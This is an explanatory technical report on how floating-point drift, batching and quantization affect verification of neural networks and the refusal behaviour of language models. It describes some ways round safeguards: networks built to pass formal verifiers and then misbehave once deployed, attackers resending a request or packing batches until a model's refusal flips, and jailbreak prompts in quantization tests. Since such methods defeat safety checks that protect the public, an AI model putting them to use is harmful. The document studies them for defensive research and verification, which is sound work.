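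The 0.5% figure also holds only if the logs and the verification server are secure, the intruder does not know which answers the server will check, and there is no other way to send data out. Rinberg and colleagues measured the figure on 500 ordinary chat prompts, and other prompts might let an intruder send out more data.

The amount of drift to allow also depends on the service. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini and arranged the answers as a branching tree. The answers diverged at about 5% of the points in the tree, compared with 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on their own server. They attribute the gap mainly to the hosted service's changing load and hardware, although the two models also differ.

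Cankaya argues that tolerance checks can limit the room for undetected differences but never remove it, whereas exact replay either passes or fails. But a match confirms only the conditions that affect the bits. If a server uses batch-invariant kernels, for example, its output doesn't depend on the batch size, so a match can't confirm how many requests the server was processing.

### Provenance, integrity and safety

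Replay supports guarantees of provenance (the declared model produced this output from this input) and integrity (nobody altered the computation or the log). Whether these guarantees require the replay to match bit for bit depends on how much the verifier wants to establish.

A customer can use a tolerance check on several thousand tokens to find out whether a company generally serves the model it advertises. The check judges a batch of answers as a whole, because a single answer is often too short. Cankaya cites an average of about 600 tokens per answer on one large platform.

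Exact replay can settle a dispute over a single answer when a tolerance check can't. Suppose a user asked a model for nerve-agent instructions, "I" and "Sure" were nearly tied as the first word of its answer, and the log contains a refusal. A refusal and a recipe could both pass a tolerance check, so a regulator couldn't be sure which one the user received. Exact replay would show which it was, provided that nobody could change the recorded batch sizes and other conditions afterwards.

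Both methods require access to the weights, so an outsider would need the developer's cooperation if the weights are secret. Both also require any outside information the model used. If the model read a live web page, the verifier has to supply the recorded copy during the rerun. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* points out that a match then shows that the output is consistent with the recorded copy, not that the page ever contained that text.

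Neither method tests whether an output was safe, or whether the model would give a recipe in answer to other prompts.

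## Mathematical proofs of safety and the arithmetic of the deployed network

A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs, while replay checks one past answer. Programs called verifiers produce such proofs, mainly for small networks that label images. Most verifiers ignore the rounding in the deployed network's arithmetic, so even when a proof is valid, its conclusion can be false for the program people use.

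### What a verifier proves

An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. A verifier starts from one input x, such as a picture of a handwritten 7, and a distance ε. It tries to prove that the label stays the same for every input within that distance:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x)

If ε allows each pixel to change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the statement covers far more pictures than anyone could test. It establishes that no small change to the picture can alter the label "7", but not that the label is right.

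*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the standard terms "sound" and "complete" to describe verifiers. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement of the kind it checks. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", which is a nuisance, but an unsound one is more dangerous because people may rely on a false guarantee.

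### Interval bound propagation

One common method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number with an interval that must contain it. Suppose input x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, input x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score for label A exceeds the score for label B by 2x₁ − x₂. A's lead then lies between 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. The lead is always positive, so the network picks A for every input in these ranges.

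In a network with several layers, the verifier passes the intervals from each layer to the next. The intervals tend to become wider than necessary because the method doesn't track how the numbers depend on each other. For x₁ − x₁, it gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero. More advanced verifiers carry formulas through the network to reduce this extra width.

The verifier's arithmetic also rounds, so the verifier rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up to keep the exact value inside. The table shows the result for a sum of five fixed numbers on a computer that keeps three significant digits. The exact total is 10.

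| Order of addition | Interval from the verifier | Total from the deployed program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 3 + 3 + 1000 − 1000 | 10 to 10 | 10 |
| 1000 + 4 + 3 + 3 − 1000 | 0 to 30 | 0 |

In the first order, the running totals are 7, 10, 1010 and 10, which all fit in three significant digits, so nothing needs rounding. In the second order, 1000 + 4 makes 1004, which doesn't fit, so the verifier records that the result lies between 1000 and 1010. Adding the two 3s raises the upper end to 1020 and then 1030, and subtracting 1000 leaves an interval from 0 to 30. The deployed program rounds to the nearest number it can store, so it loses the 4 and both 3s and ends with 0.

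Both intervals contain the exact total. But if the verifier adds in the first order and the program in the second, the program's total of 0 falls outside the verifier's interval. A proof that the total exceeds 5 would then be mathematically correct even though the program computes 0.

### The first false proofs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, first showed that a real verifier can prove a label stable when the deployed network's label is not. They trained two small networks, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). With MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in principle, they proved that the labels of certain pictures would not change within a given distance. Then they searched within that distance for a picture that the deployed network labelled differently.

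They tried 32 pictures from each of the two collections on five implementations of the same kind of layer, and the search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in 8 of 64 cases on one GPU implementation and in 32 of 64 on another, which uses a faster method with larger rounding errors.

These rates don't estimate how often a proof about an ordinary picture fails. Jia and Rinard changed the brightness of each picture until MIPVerify could only just prove its label stable, so that a tiny rounding error could break the claim. A less precise verifier, CROWN, proved the label stable for 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but for none of the altered ones, because its loose bounds happened to leave enough room for rounding.

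Jia and Rinard warn against relying on such luck. When they designed the network as well as the inputs, they could make CROWN give false results too. They also reject the shortcut of proving a claim for a distance of 0.1 and asserting it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that this margin is large enough to cover the rounding error.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness, which earlier work had often conflated. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they hold for every value the network can compute in its deployment environment. If the order of addition varies between runs, one input can produce several outputs, and a practically sound proof has to cover them all.

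The mathematical results concern plain sums, which every neural network contains. By Proposition 6.1, an interval computed in any order contains the exact total. Also by Proposition 6.1, if the verifier uses the order that gives the program's smallest possible total, the lower end of the interval is no higher than that total, and the same applies to the largest total and the upper end. When the program always uses one order, that order gives both the smallest and the largest total, so a verifier that follows it is practically sound. In the table, each interval contains the program's total for the same order.

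Proposition 6.2 shows that if the environment allows every order of addition, there is some sum, and some order for the verifier to use, for which the interval misses a total that the program could compute. For example, the interval from 10 to 10 in the table misses 0.

A verifier might try to avoid the problem by finding and using the worst order. Proposition 6.3 shows that two obvious candidates, adding the numbers from largest to smallest and sorting them by absolute size, don't always give the smallest total. Szász and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method could do it quickly for every large sum. They cite a proof for a very similar problem.

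Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none was practically sound. An attacker who knows enough about the deployment environment can build a network that passes verification and misbehaves once deployed. Some verifiers detected the easier cases, but the researchers attributed this to luck because no theorem guaranteed detection.

### Following one order or allowing for all of them

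The two propositions give a better argument for determinism than Dunham's because they concern the safety claim itself, not just the checking of a log. If a server always adds in one order, a verifier can follow that order and needs to cover only one output per input. Szász and colleagues call deterministic environments "a great advantage" for this reason.

However, the verifier benefits only if it has the order of operations, which it lacks when a deterministic server's kernels are secret. A server that varies among a few known orders isn't deterministic, but a verifier could run its proof once for each order. If the order depended only on the batch size, and the server handled at most 64 requests at once, 64 proofs would be enough.

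Matching an order of operations exactly is hard, as the mismatch in Cankaya's emulation of an H100 showed. A proof based on the wrong kernel would have the same flaw as the table's first interval. The developer would also need a new proof whenever a new chip or software update changed the order.

The alternative is to allow for every order at once. Suppose each addition changes its result by at most a fraction u through rounding. For a sum of n numbers, whatever the order,

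error ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Rounding to three significant digits changes a number by at most half a percent, so u is 0.005. The sizes of the five numbers in the table add up to 2010, which gives a maximum error of about 40. The program's total must therefore lie between about −31 and 51. This range doesn't prove that the total exceeds 5, and in fact one order gives 0. If the three small numbers were 40, 30 and 30 instead, the exact total would be 100 and the maximum error about 42, so every order would give a total above 5.

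A proof of this kind doesn't need a deterministic server, but the verifier can't prove claims that hold only by a narrow margin, even when they are true for the order the server uses. By contrast, a verifier that followed the first order in the table could prove that the total is exactly 10.

Jia and Rinard describe a way to avoid this trade-off by restricting the network's values to a grid. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error never reaches 0.005, the computer can round 0.573 back to 0.57 and remove the error. The whole-number arithmetic of Karim's engine achieves the same thing more directly. Either way, the developer has to verify the restricted network, which may behave differently from the original.

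### A certificate with an allowance for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, takes the second approach. The method builds on a quick check that uses the margin, the amount by which the winning label's score exceeds another label's score. It also uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change for each unit of distance between inputs. In exact arithmetic, the label is stable within a distance ε if the margin m at x satisfies, for every other label,

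m > Lε

If the margin is 2, L is 4 and the distance is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.2, so the label stays the same.

A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be as close together as anyone likes and still round to different values, which makes the output jump by a fixed amount. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and subtracts an allowance for rounding. If m̂ is the margin that the deployed network computes at x, the condition becomes

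m̂ − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

The proof moves from the deployed network to the exact one and back. At x, the exact margin may be lower than the computed one by up to E₁. Between x and a nearby input, the exact margin can fall by up to Lε. At the nearby input, rounding can make the computed margin lower than the exact one by up to E₂. If E₁ is 0.1 and E₂ is 0.2, the example above still passes, with 0.5 to spare. A computed margin of 1.4 would pass the ordinary check but fail this one.

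Murray calculates the allowances layer by layer. Let Dₖ be the most that rounding can have moved the values after layer k. Then

Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ

Here αₖ is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply an error it receives, and βₖ is the new rounding error it adds. The input is exact, so D₀ is zero. Larger numbers have larger rounding errors, so βₖ increases with the size of the values in the layer. A separate check ensures that no value becomes too large for the number format.

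The rounding bound behind βₖ holds for any order of addition, so the certificate covers every order the server might use, provided that each operation follows standard rounding rules. Certifying a deployed network's behaviour therefore doesn't always require identical bits.

Murray checked the theory behind the certificate with the proof assistant Rocq, but the machine-checked proof assumes one sequential order, and the argument for other orders relies on a standard textbook result. The program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. The theory also doesn't cover fused operations or specialised chip instructions, which are common in the servers that run language models.

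### What the allowance costs

Murray first showed that the allowance was necessary. The ordinary check overestimates how sensitive a network is, but not always by enough to cover the rounding. Even a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations exactly issued false certificates. For normally trained networks, these occurred only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. A search at the distances researchers normally use found none.

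When Murray altered networks' weights to enlarge the rounding errors, the same search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates for ordinary test pictures. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals, and the old certifier could not distinguish them from the originals. The new certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found. The danger was therefore slight for an honest developer of a small 32-bit network, but a buyer who doesn't trust the developer has reason to want the allowance.

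The next table shows how many test inputs each method certified in 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS is a physics task, and the two EMNIST tasks involve handwritten characters.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding allowance | With allowance and 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
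| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The allowance caused a loss of 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of the tasks and 27.2 points on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 loss to the task. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost only 1.2 points, so the size of the network doesn't explain the difference. The allowance grows with the size of the input, while the permitted change Lε grows with ε. On CIFAR-10 the input was about 207 times as large as ε, compared with 35 times on the EMNIST task.

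The last column shows how much a developer can recover by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and replacing some worst-case figures with measurements from that run. Using these measurements doesn't make the certificate depend on a particular order of addition, because E₂ still allows for any order at every nearby input.

Precision matters more than any of these refinements. In 64-bit arithmetic, the allowance for rounding error did not reduce the number of certified inputs, but in float16 the method certified none. The first layer of the MNIST network adds 784 products. The bound allows an error of about 0.005% of their combined size in 32-bit arithmetic and about 47% in float16. Wider layers also increase the loss in certified inputs, which rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points on the HIGGS task as layer width grew from 128 to 1,024.

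Accounting for rounding reduces the number of inputs a verifier can certify, and the size of the drop also depends on how the verifier handles rounding. Murray compared the new certifier with ERAN, an older set of verifiers, by the share of CIFAR-10 images that each certified and labelled correctly. With rounding included, ERAN's share fell from 41% to 3%, while the new certifier's fell from 36% to 28%. The test was easier for ERAN, which had to cover a smaller range of inputs and counted only part of the rounding.

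Murray describes ERAN as sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues defeated the ERAN verifiers they tested. The disagreement may come from different standards, since Szász and colleagues expect a verifier to cover every number format and order of addition that might occur in deployment.

Szász and colleagues also predict that practical soundness will require an impractical amount of computation without strong assumptions about the environment. Murray's method suggests that this is too pessimistic for small networks. It takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a calculation of seconds to minutes for each network. It still assumes a known number format and rounding rule, but it uses a looser bound that covers all orders of operations, so it doesn't have to search for the worst one, which is the step they expect to be hard.

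### How far this is from a language model

Murray's networks have at most 12 hidden layers, and the smallest has about 216,000 parameters, while current language models have billions. The theory also requires activation functions, the simple operations between layers, that don't round their results. Language models use the transformer architecture, which depends on exponentials and divisions, and these operations involve rounding.

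Most verifiers for transformers assume exact arithmetic. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) calculates exact bounds for one step of attention. The paper states that its ordinary GPU results are not floating-point certificates, and it provides a slower version that rounds its intervals outward. That version accounts for rounding in the verifier, but its bounds still apply to the network computed in exact arithmetic, not to the deployed network, which rounds its own calculations.

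A proof about a deployed transformer would need a limit on the rounding error of the whole model. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) derive worst-case bounds for a transformer's parts, and some of these bounds are encouraging. Attention adds up one weight for every earlier token, so a simple bound on the relative error grows with the length of the text. In practice, a few tokens often hold nearly all the weight, which allows a tighter bound. For a text of a million tokens in which 100 matter, the tighter bound in 32-bit arithmetic is about 140 rounding units, compared with about a million for the simple one.

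This improvement depends on adding the weights one after another, with the largest near the start. A different summation method would need its own analysis, so here too knowing the order allows a tighter proof.

The bounds for the parts are hard to combine into a useful bound for a whole model. Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, state that worst-case bounds for deep networks grow exponentially with depth. Suppose that each of 32 layers could at most double an error, and that the first rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The bound after the last layer would be

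2³² × 2⁻²⁴ = 256

In the nerve-agent example, "I" leads "Sure" by a logit gap of 2, so a bound of 256 would be useless. The doubling is only an illustration, but the drift in the 32-bit tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B was many orders of magnitude smaller. *TTrace* (2025), a study of errors in training, estimated that the rounding error in GPT and Llama models is a small multiple of the format's precision.

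The difference arises because a worst-case bound assumes that every layer amplifies the error as much as it can and that no errors cancel, which rarely happens in practice. But TTrace made its estimates by slightly changing the model's input, and like the drift measurements of Chu and colleagues, they don't set an upper limit on the error.

*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* also doesn't cover the reuse of stored values or mixture-of-experts models, both of which are found on real servers. Its analysis stops before the final multiplication that produces the logits, so even a tight result would need another step to be comparable with a logit gap.

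Two responses to these loose bounds look promising. The first is to reduce the error where it matters most. The LAMP method predicts which results the next operation will amplify and recomputes only those more precisely. On GPT-2 models, recomputing about 1% of the selected products improved accuracy by up to a factor of 100. The method controls the error at each step but doesn't provide a useful bound for the whole model.

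The second is to calculate a separate error limit for each value as the model runs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) does this through the stages of attention to check that a provider ran the model it advertised. The paper shows why a fixed percentage tolerance can't give a guarantee. When large numbers cancel, as 1000 and −1000 do in the table of sums, an error that is small relative to the inputs can be as large as the result. The paper's error limits are sound but wider than they need to be.

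*TAO* (2025) avoids error bounds that grow with depth by checking each operation separately. It combines mathematical rounding bounds with error limits based on measurements. If two parties disagree about an output, the procedure traces the dispute to a single operation and checks it. This can help establish whether the model's operator ran the right computation, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to a new prompt.

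A more modest use of tight rounding bounds would be to prove that a model's answer to an already tested prompt doesn't depend on the order of addition. Suppose that in the test, the logit for "I", the first word of a refusal, was 2 higher than any other. If the rounding error of each logit were always less than 0.5, greedy decoding would pick "I" in every order of addition. The developer would have to repeat the calculation for each later token, since the first word doesn't determine the rest of the answer. Nobody has published a bound this tight for a full-size language model in the 16-bit formats that servers normally use.

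Exact arithmetic would not remove another obstacle to proofs about untested prompts. Before a verifier could prove that a model refuses every request for nerve-agent instructions, somebody would have to define mathematically which prompts are such requests and which answers count as refusals. Pictures separated by a small mathematical distance tend to look alike, but requests for nerve-agent instructions can share almost no words, and changing one word can make a dangerous request harmless.

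## How often numerical drift changes a refusal

No one has yet proved a limit on how much rounding can change a full-size language model's refusals, so researchers have to run models and count the refusals that change. The most direct counts come from a workshop paper by Kadadekar, an independent researcher, which combines four studies labelled A to D. The studies tested no model with more than 15 billion parameters, and no other group appears to have repeated them.

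### The paired design

Kadadekar gives a model the same prompt under two serving conditions, for example alone and in a batch of eight, and compares the labels of the two answers. The weights stay the same and the model uses greedy decoding, so only the serving conditions can cause a difference.

Suppose a tester tries n dangerous prompts. Let b be the number that the model refuses alone but answers in a batch, and let c be the number that it answers alone but refuses in a batch. Then

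share of labels that flip = (b + c) / n

change in the compliance rate = (b − c) / n

If 10 prompts out of 1,000 flip from refusal to compliance and another 10 flip the other way, 2% of the labels change but the compliance rate stays the same. A tester can use the share of flipped labels to judge how far to rely on a single answer, and the change in the compliance rate to judge whether batching makes the model less safe overall.

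Kadadekar also asks the models ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control. If batching changed those answers as often as it changed refusals, the cause would be general instability rather than a weakness specific to refusals.

The rates below cover more than refusals because the safety labels include answers to questions that test for social bias. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), a longer account of Study A, also counts truthfulness questions as safety questions.

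### Study A: three small models

Study A has 31,410 scored rows from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, run on a laptop GPU. In batches of up to 32, safety labels flipped in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%, according to an automatic scoring program, so refusals seemed almost four times as fragile as other answers.

Most of the apparent flips were scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 candidate rows and judged that the behaviour had really changed in only 17. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. The program that detected refusals did not handle curly apostrophes, and fixing this bug removed 5 of 49 apparent flips.

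The paper's corrected rate of about 0.16% is the automatic rate multiplied by the share of real flips. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), a longer synthesis of the same research, calculates this as 27% of 0.6%. Starting from 0.51% would give 0.14%. With only 63 rows reviewed, the true share of real flips could plausibly be from 18% to 39%, giving a corrected rate of about 0.11% to 0.23%. The correction also assumes that the program missed no real flips, since the review covered only the candidates it flagged. A single reviewer made all the judgements.

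The corrected rate is close to the 0.14% for capability questions. Many of those are multiple-choice, which a program can score more reliably than a refusal, so scoring errors could explain most of the apparent difference between the refusal and capability rates.

A smaller repeat of the study used 187 prompts per model, chosen because they had flipped before or seemed close to flipping. Batching changed the text of 7% to 11% of the answers, but it flipped only 27 of 1,605 safety labels (1.68%) and 5 of 1,200 capability labels (0.42%). The safety results come from 107 prompts, each tested on three models at five batch sizes, so a single prompt can account for up to five flips on the same model. The smallest model had one safety flip at each batch size, possibly on the same prompt every time.

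### Study B: fifteen models

Study B extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. The share of safety labels that flipped ranged from 0.00% for TinyLlama to 2.39% for Phi-2. Across all models, safety labels flipped about as often as capability labels, so the imbalance in Study A did not recur.

Kadadekar found no link between a model's fragility and how its developers trained it to behave safely. An earlier version of the analysis had found one, but some of its categories contained only one model, and the link disappeared when the groups were balanced. Fifteen models are still too few to rule out a moderate effect.

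The best predictor of the share of safety labels that flipped was the share of answers whose text changed at all under batching, with a correlation of 0.91. As a rule of thumb, Banterhearts Research Lab suggests that if more than 15% of a model's answers change, more than 1% of its safety labels probably flip. This check is easy to run because comparing two texts requires no judgement about their content.

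Part of that correlation is unavoidable, though, because a label can't flip unless the text changes, and every change in wording is another chance for the scoring program to make a mistake. Study B used only automatic scoring. If the same share of its flips were false as in Study A, the real rates would be about a quarter of those reported, and the ranking of the models could change too.

### Study C: the other requests in the batch

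An attacker might try to weaken another user's refusals by filling the same batch with chosen requests. Study C tested whether the content of the other requests matters, using 14,250 records, batches of eight and five kinds of batch. A second model scored each answer without being shown what else had been in the batch.

The content of the other requests made no detectable difference to the overall results, but the study could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more. According to Banterhearts Research Lab, only about two to four of 468 prompts flipped per model in each condition. That is less than 1%, so the study could easily have missed an effect of this size. Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, so many of the comparisons may not have tested the effect of the other requests.

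Of the 31 flips, 28 made the answer less safe. A split this uneven would be extremely rare if the flips were independent and equally likely to go either way. But they come from three conditions, and if the same prompts flipped in each, there may be only about ten independent cases. In the most uneven single condition, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006).

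The direction of the flips varies a great deal between the studies:

| Study | Flips to a less safe answer | Flips to a safer answer | Less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, after rescoring | 26 | 18 | 59% |
| A, repeat on fragile prompts | 16 | 6 | 73% |
| B | 81 | 159 | 34% |
| C | 28 | 3 | 90% |

Running a prompt alone is one more order of addition, so if rounding only broke ties at random, about half the flips would go in each direction. The first row is consistent with that, since chance would produce a split at least as uneven about 30% of the time. The splits in Studies B and C are both hard to explain by chance, but they lean in opposite directions. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, and either difference could be the reason. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that batching makes models safer or less safe.

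### Study D: the same prompts on batch-invariant kernels

Study D tested whether standard kernels caused the flips. Kadadekar took 55 rows from Study A that still counted as flips after rescoring and ran each on an H100, once with vLLM's standard kernels and once in its batch-invariant mode. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed. No labels or texts changed in batch-invariant mode.

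This is strong evidence that the choice of kernel caused the flips. If it made no difference, each of the 22 flips would have been equally likely in either mode, and the chance of all 22 appearing with the standard kernels would be about one in four million.

It is much weaker evidence that the rate in batch-invariant mode is zero. If each prompt had a probability p of flipping, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no flips in 55 prompts would be

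(1 − p)⁵⁵

This equals 5% when p is about 5.3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 5% for prompts as fragile as these. The kernels' design is a better reason to expect no flips, although Qin and colleagues' results for Gemma3-4B show that the design doesn't fully work on every model.

The 22 flips out of 55 do not measure how common flips are, because Kadadekar chose prompts that had flipped before. This choice made sense because, at a rate of 0.16%, a random set of 55 prompts would probably contain no flips with either kind of kernel, so it would not show whether the kernels differ.

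More than half of the chosen prompts did not flip on the H100, and of the 22 that did, only 15 flipped in the original direction. Some of the original flips may have been scoring errors, but the result also suggests that each combination of chip and software has its own set of fragile prompts. A developer who fixes the fragile prompts on one machine may find different ones on another.

### Which answer the kernels fix

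Batch-invariant kernels may make a model give the unsafe answer to a prompt every time, and the flips in Study A give an idea of how often that could happen. Of the 44 flips in the first row of the table, 26 went from a safe answer when the prompt ran alone to an unsafe one in a batch, and 18 went from unsafe to safe. If batch-invariant kernels reproduced the answers that prompts get when run alone, those 18 prompts would always get an unsafe answer.

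Suppose the request for nerve-agent instructions is one of those 18 prompts. On an ordinary server, an attacker might have to send it several times before the server load led the model to comply. On a batch-invariant server with greedy decoding, the request would work every time. The developer could also find the problem with a single test and retrain the model or block the request.

### From test prompts to real users

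The 0.16% is a share of test results and doesn't measure how often drift causes harm in real conversations. The test sets contain a high proportion of dangerous requests, which are rare in ordinary use. The figure also includes flips in both directions.

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and one in 10,000 asks for something dangerous. If drift flipped the model's decision on 0.16% of those 10,000 dangerous requests, there would be 16 flips a day. If half went each way, eight users would get a dangerous answer instead of a refusal and eight would get the reverse, so drift would not change the total number of dangerous answers. If the model complied with 1% of dangerous requests, that total would be about 100 a day.

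The rate in real services could be higher or lower. Attackers look for prompts that a model only just refuses, and choosing fragile prompts raised the automatic flip rate in Study A from 0.51% to 1.68%. On the other hand, a small model that stops refusing may still give a useless answer. Kadadekar also compared prompts run in batches with prompts run alone, but on a busy server the more relevant comparison is between one batch and another.

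### A larger numerical change

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. In a typical 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of only 16 values. Quantization shows what larger numerical errors can do to refusals, though it isn't numerical drift because it changes the model itself.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares versions of six models in several formats. In the table, names beginning with Q are formats for running models on personal computers, and the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample data to decide how to round. The third column counts versions that refused at least 10 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original, while their text quality dropped by no more than 2 points.

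| Format | Versions tested | Refusals fell, quality did not | Largest change in judged refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

Of the three of these formats that use about 4 bits, Q4_K_M barely changed the number of refusals, while AWQ and GPTQ removed more than half of them in the worst cases. A developer who checked only text quality would have approved nine versions whose refusal rates had fallen by 12 to 68 percentage points on the paper's direct test.

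Other studies found less damage. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit AWQ quantization did not raise the attack success rate for seven of the nine models tested. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Mistral models and found that no single 4-bit method was always best.

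*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) helps explain the disagreement by separating flips from changes in the overall rate. In one test, Kaya gave three small models the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let them continue. A positive change in the table means more harmful answers.

| Model | Labels flipped, 8-bit | Change in rate, 8-bit | Labels flipped, 4-bit | Change in rate, 4-bit |
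|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% | −1.6 points |

The 8-bit copies flipped up to a tenth of the labels, but none of the changes in the rate of harmful answers was distinguishable from zero. Only one 4-bit copy, Qwen2.5-3B, clearly became less safe. It flipped 68 requests to a harmful answer and 33 away from one, so the rate rose by (68 − 33) / 562, or 6.2 points. These flip rates are far higher than in Study A partly because a forced start brings many answers close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

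When Kaya used 400 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals) without a forced start, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of them and the original with 45.0%. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance did not mean that it had become better at recognising harmful requests.

Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have had the same effect. Kaya built versions with the 4-bit rounding error subtracted from the original weights instead of added, with the error's values shuffled, and with random noise of the same size in its place. The shuffled and random versions changed the rate of harmful answers by an average of only +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, each in the setting where the real error had an effect. Reversing the error seemed to push each model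 the opposite way, although neither result was significant by itself. With half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B already complied 5.8 points less often, even though its ability to predict ordinary text had hardly changed.

This suggests that errors without a consistent pattern mostly flip labels in both directions and leave the overall rate unchanged, while errors with a particular pattern can shift a model's behavior in one direction. Numerical drift is probably the first kind, because the rounding error in a sum varies with the numbers being added, whereas a weight that is slightly too high is too high for every prompt. But a kernel that always adds in the same order produces errors with some pattern, so the finding in Study C that 28 of 31 flips were unsafe is worth testing on a larger sample.

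Kaya's results also depend heavily on the labelling. The measured rise in harmful answers for Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points with a judge model's labels and 19.4 points with hand labels (95% interval 6 to 33). Many answers reached the length limit just as the model was starting to comply, and the judge model tended not to label those as harmful. As in Study A, one person did all the hand labelling.

Banterhearts Research Lab concludes that quantization affects safety about 100 times as much as batching does. That ratio fits the worst formats, which changed refusals by tens of points, compared with a few tenths of a point for batching. It exaggerates the difference for the milder formats, where the largest change in judged refusals was under 3 points. An operator who uses AWQ or GPTQ should test how it affects refusals before considering batch sizes.

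### Larger models

No published study appears to have measured how often drift alone changes refusals in a model with more than 15 billion parameters. The closest evidence is in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, for which Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. They reduced the precision of the values that a server stores for earlier tokens, without changing the weights.

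Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text rose by only 3%. On Qwen2.5-7B, a common 8-bit floating-point format produced a flip rate of 30.3%, about 150 times the rate for a simulated 8-bit format with evenly spaced values. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied widely between model families, and Xu and colleagues found no setting safe for all of them.

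These errors are much larger than drift, so they don't show how often drift would flip a refusal in a 72-billion-parameter model. A large, well-trained model may refuse clearly dangerous requests by a wide logit gap, which drift would rarely close. But Chu and colleagues needed the highest safety threshold for a reasoning model, and such a model may write thousands of tokens before it decides whether to refuse. A changed token anywhere in that reasoning could change the decision. Settling the question would take measurements.

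### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file search or a web browser. The result of each step becomes part of the input to the next, so one token flip can make two runs take different steps afterward.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts by coding agents to fix bugs in real software, running each of 500 tasks ten times under every setup. With Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model, one temperature-zero setup solved 35.4% of the tasks in an average run but about 60% in at least one of five runs. The outcome of at least a quarter of the tasks therefore varied between runs, although the overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. Kaya's 8-bit copies similarly had a fairly stable average despite many individual changes.

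Drift is only one possible cause of that variation. The agents' tools can return different results or take different amounts of time, and Devstral-2 ran on its developer's servers, where other conditions could change.

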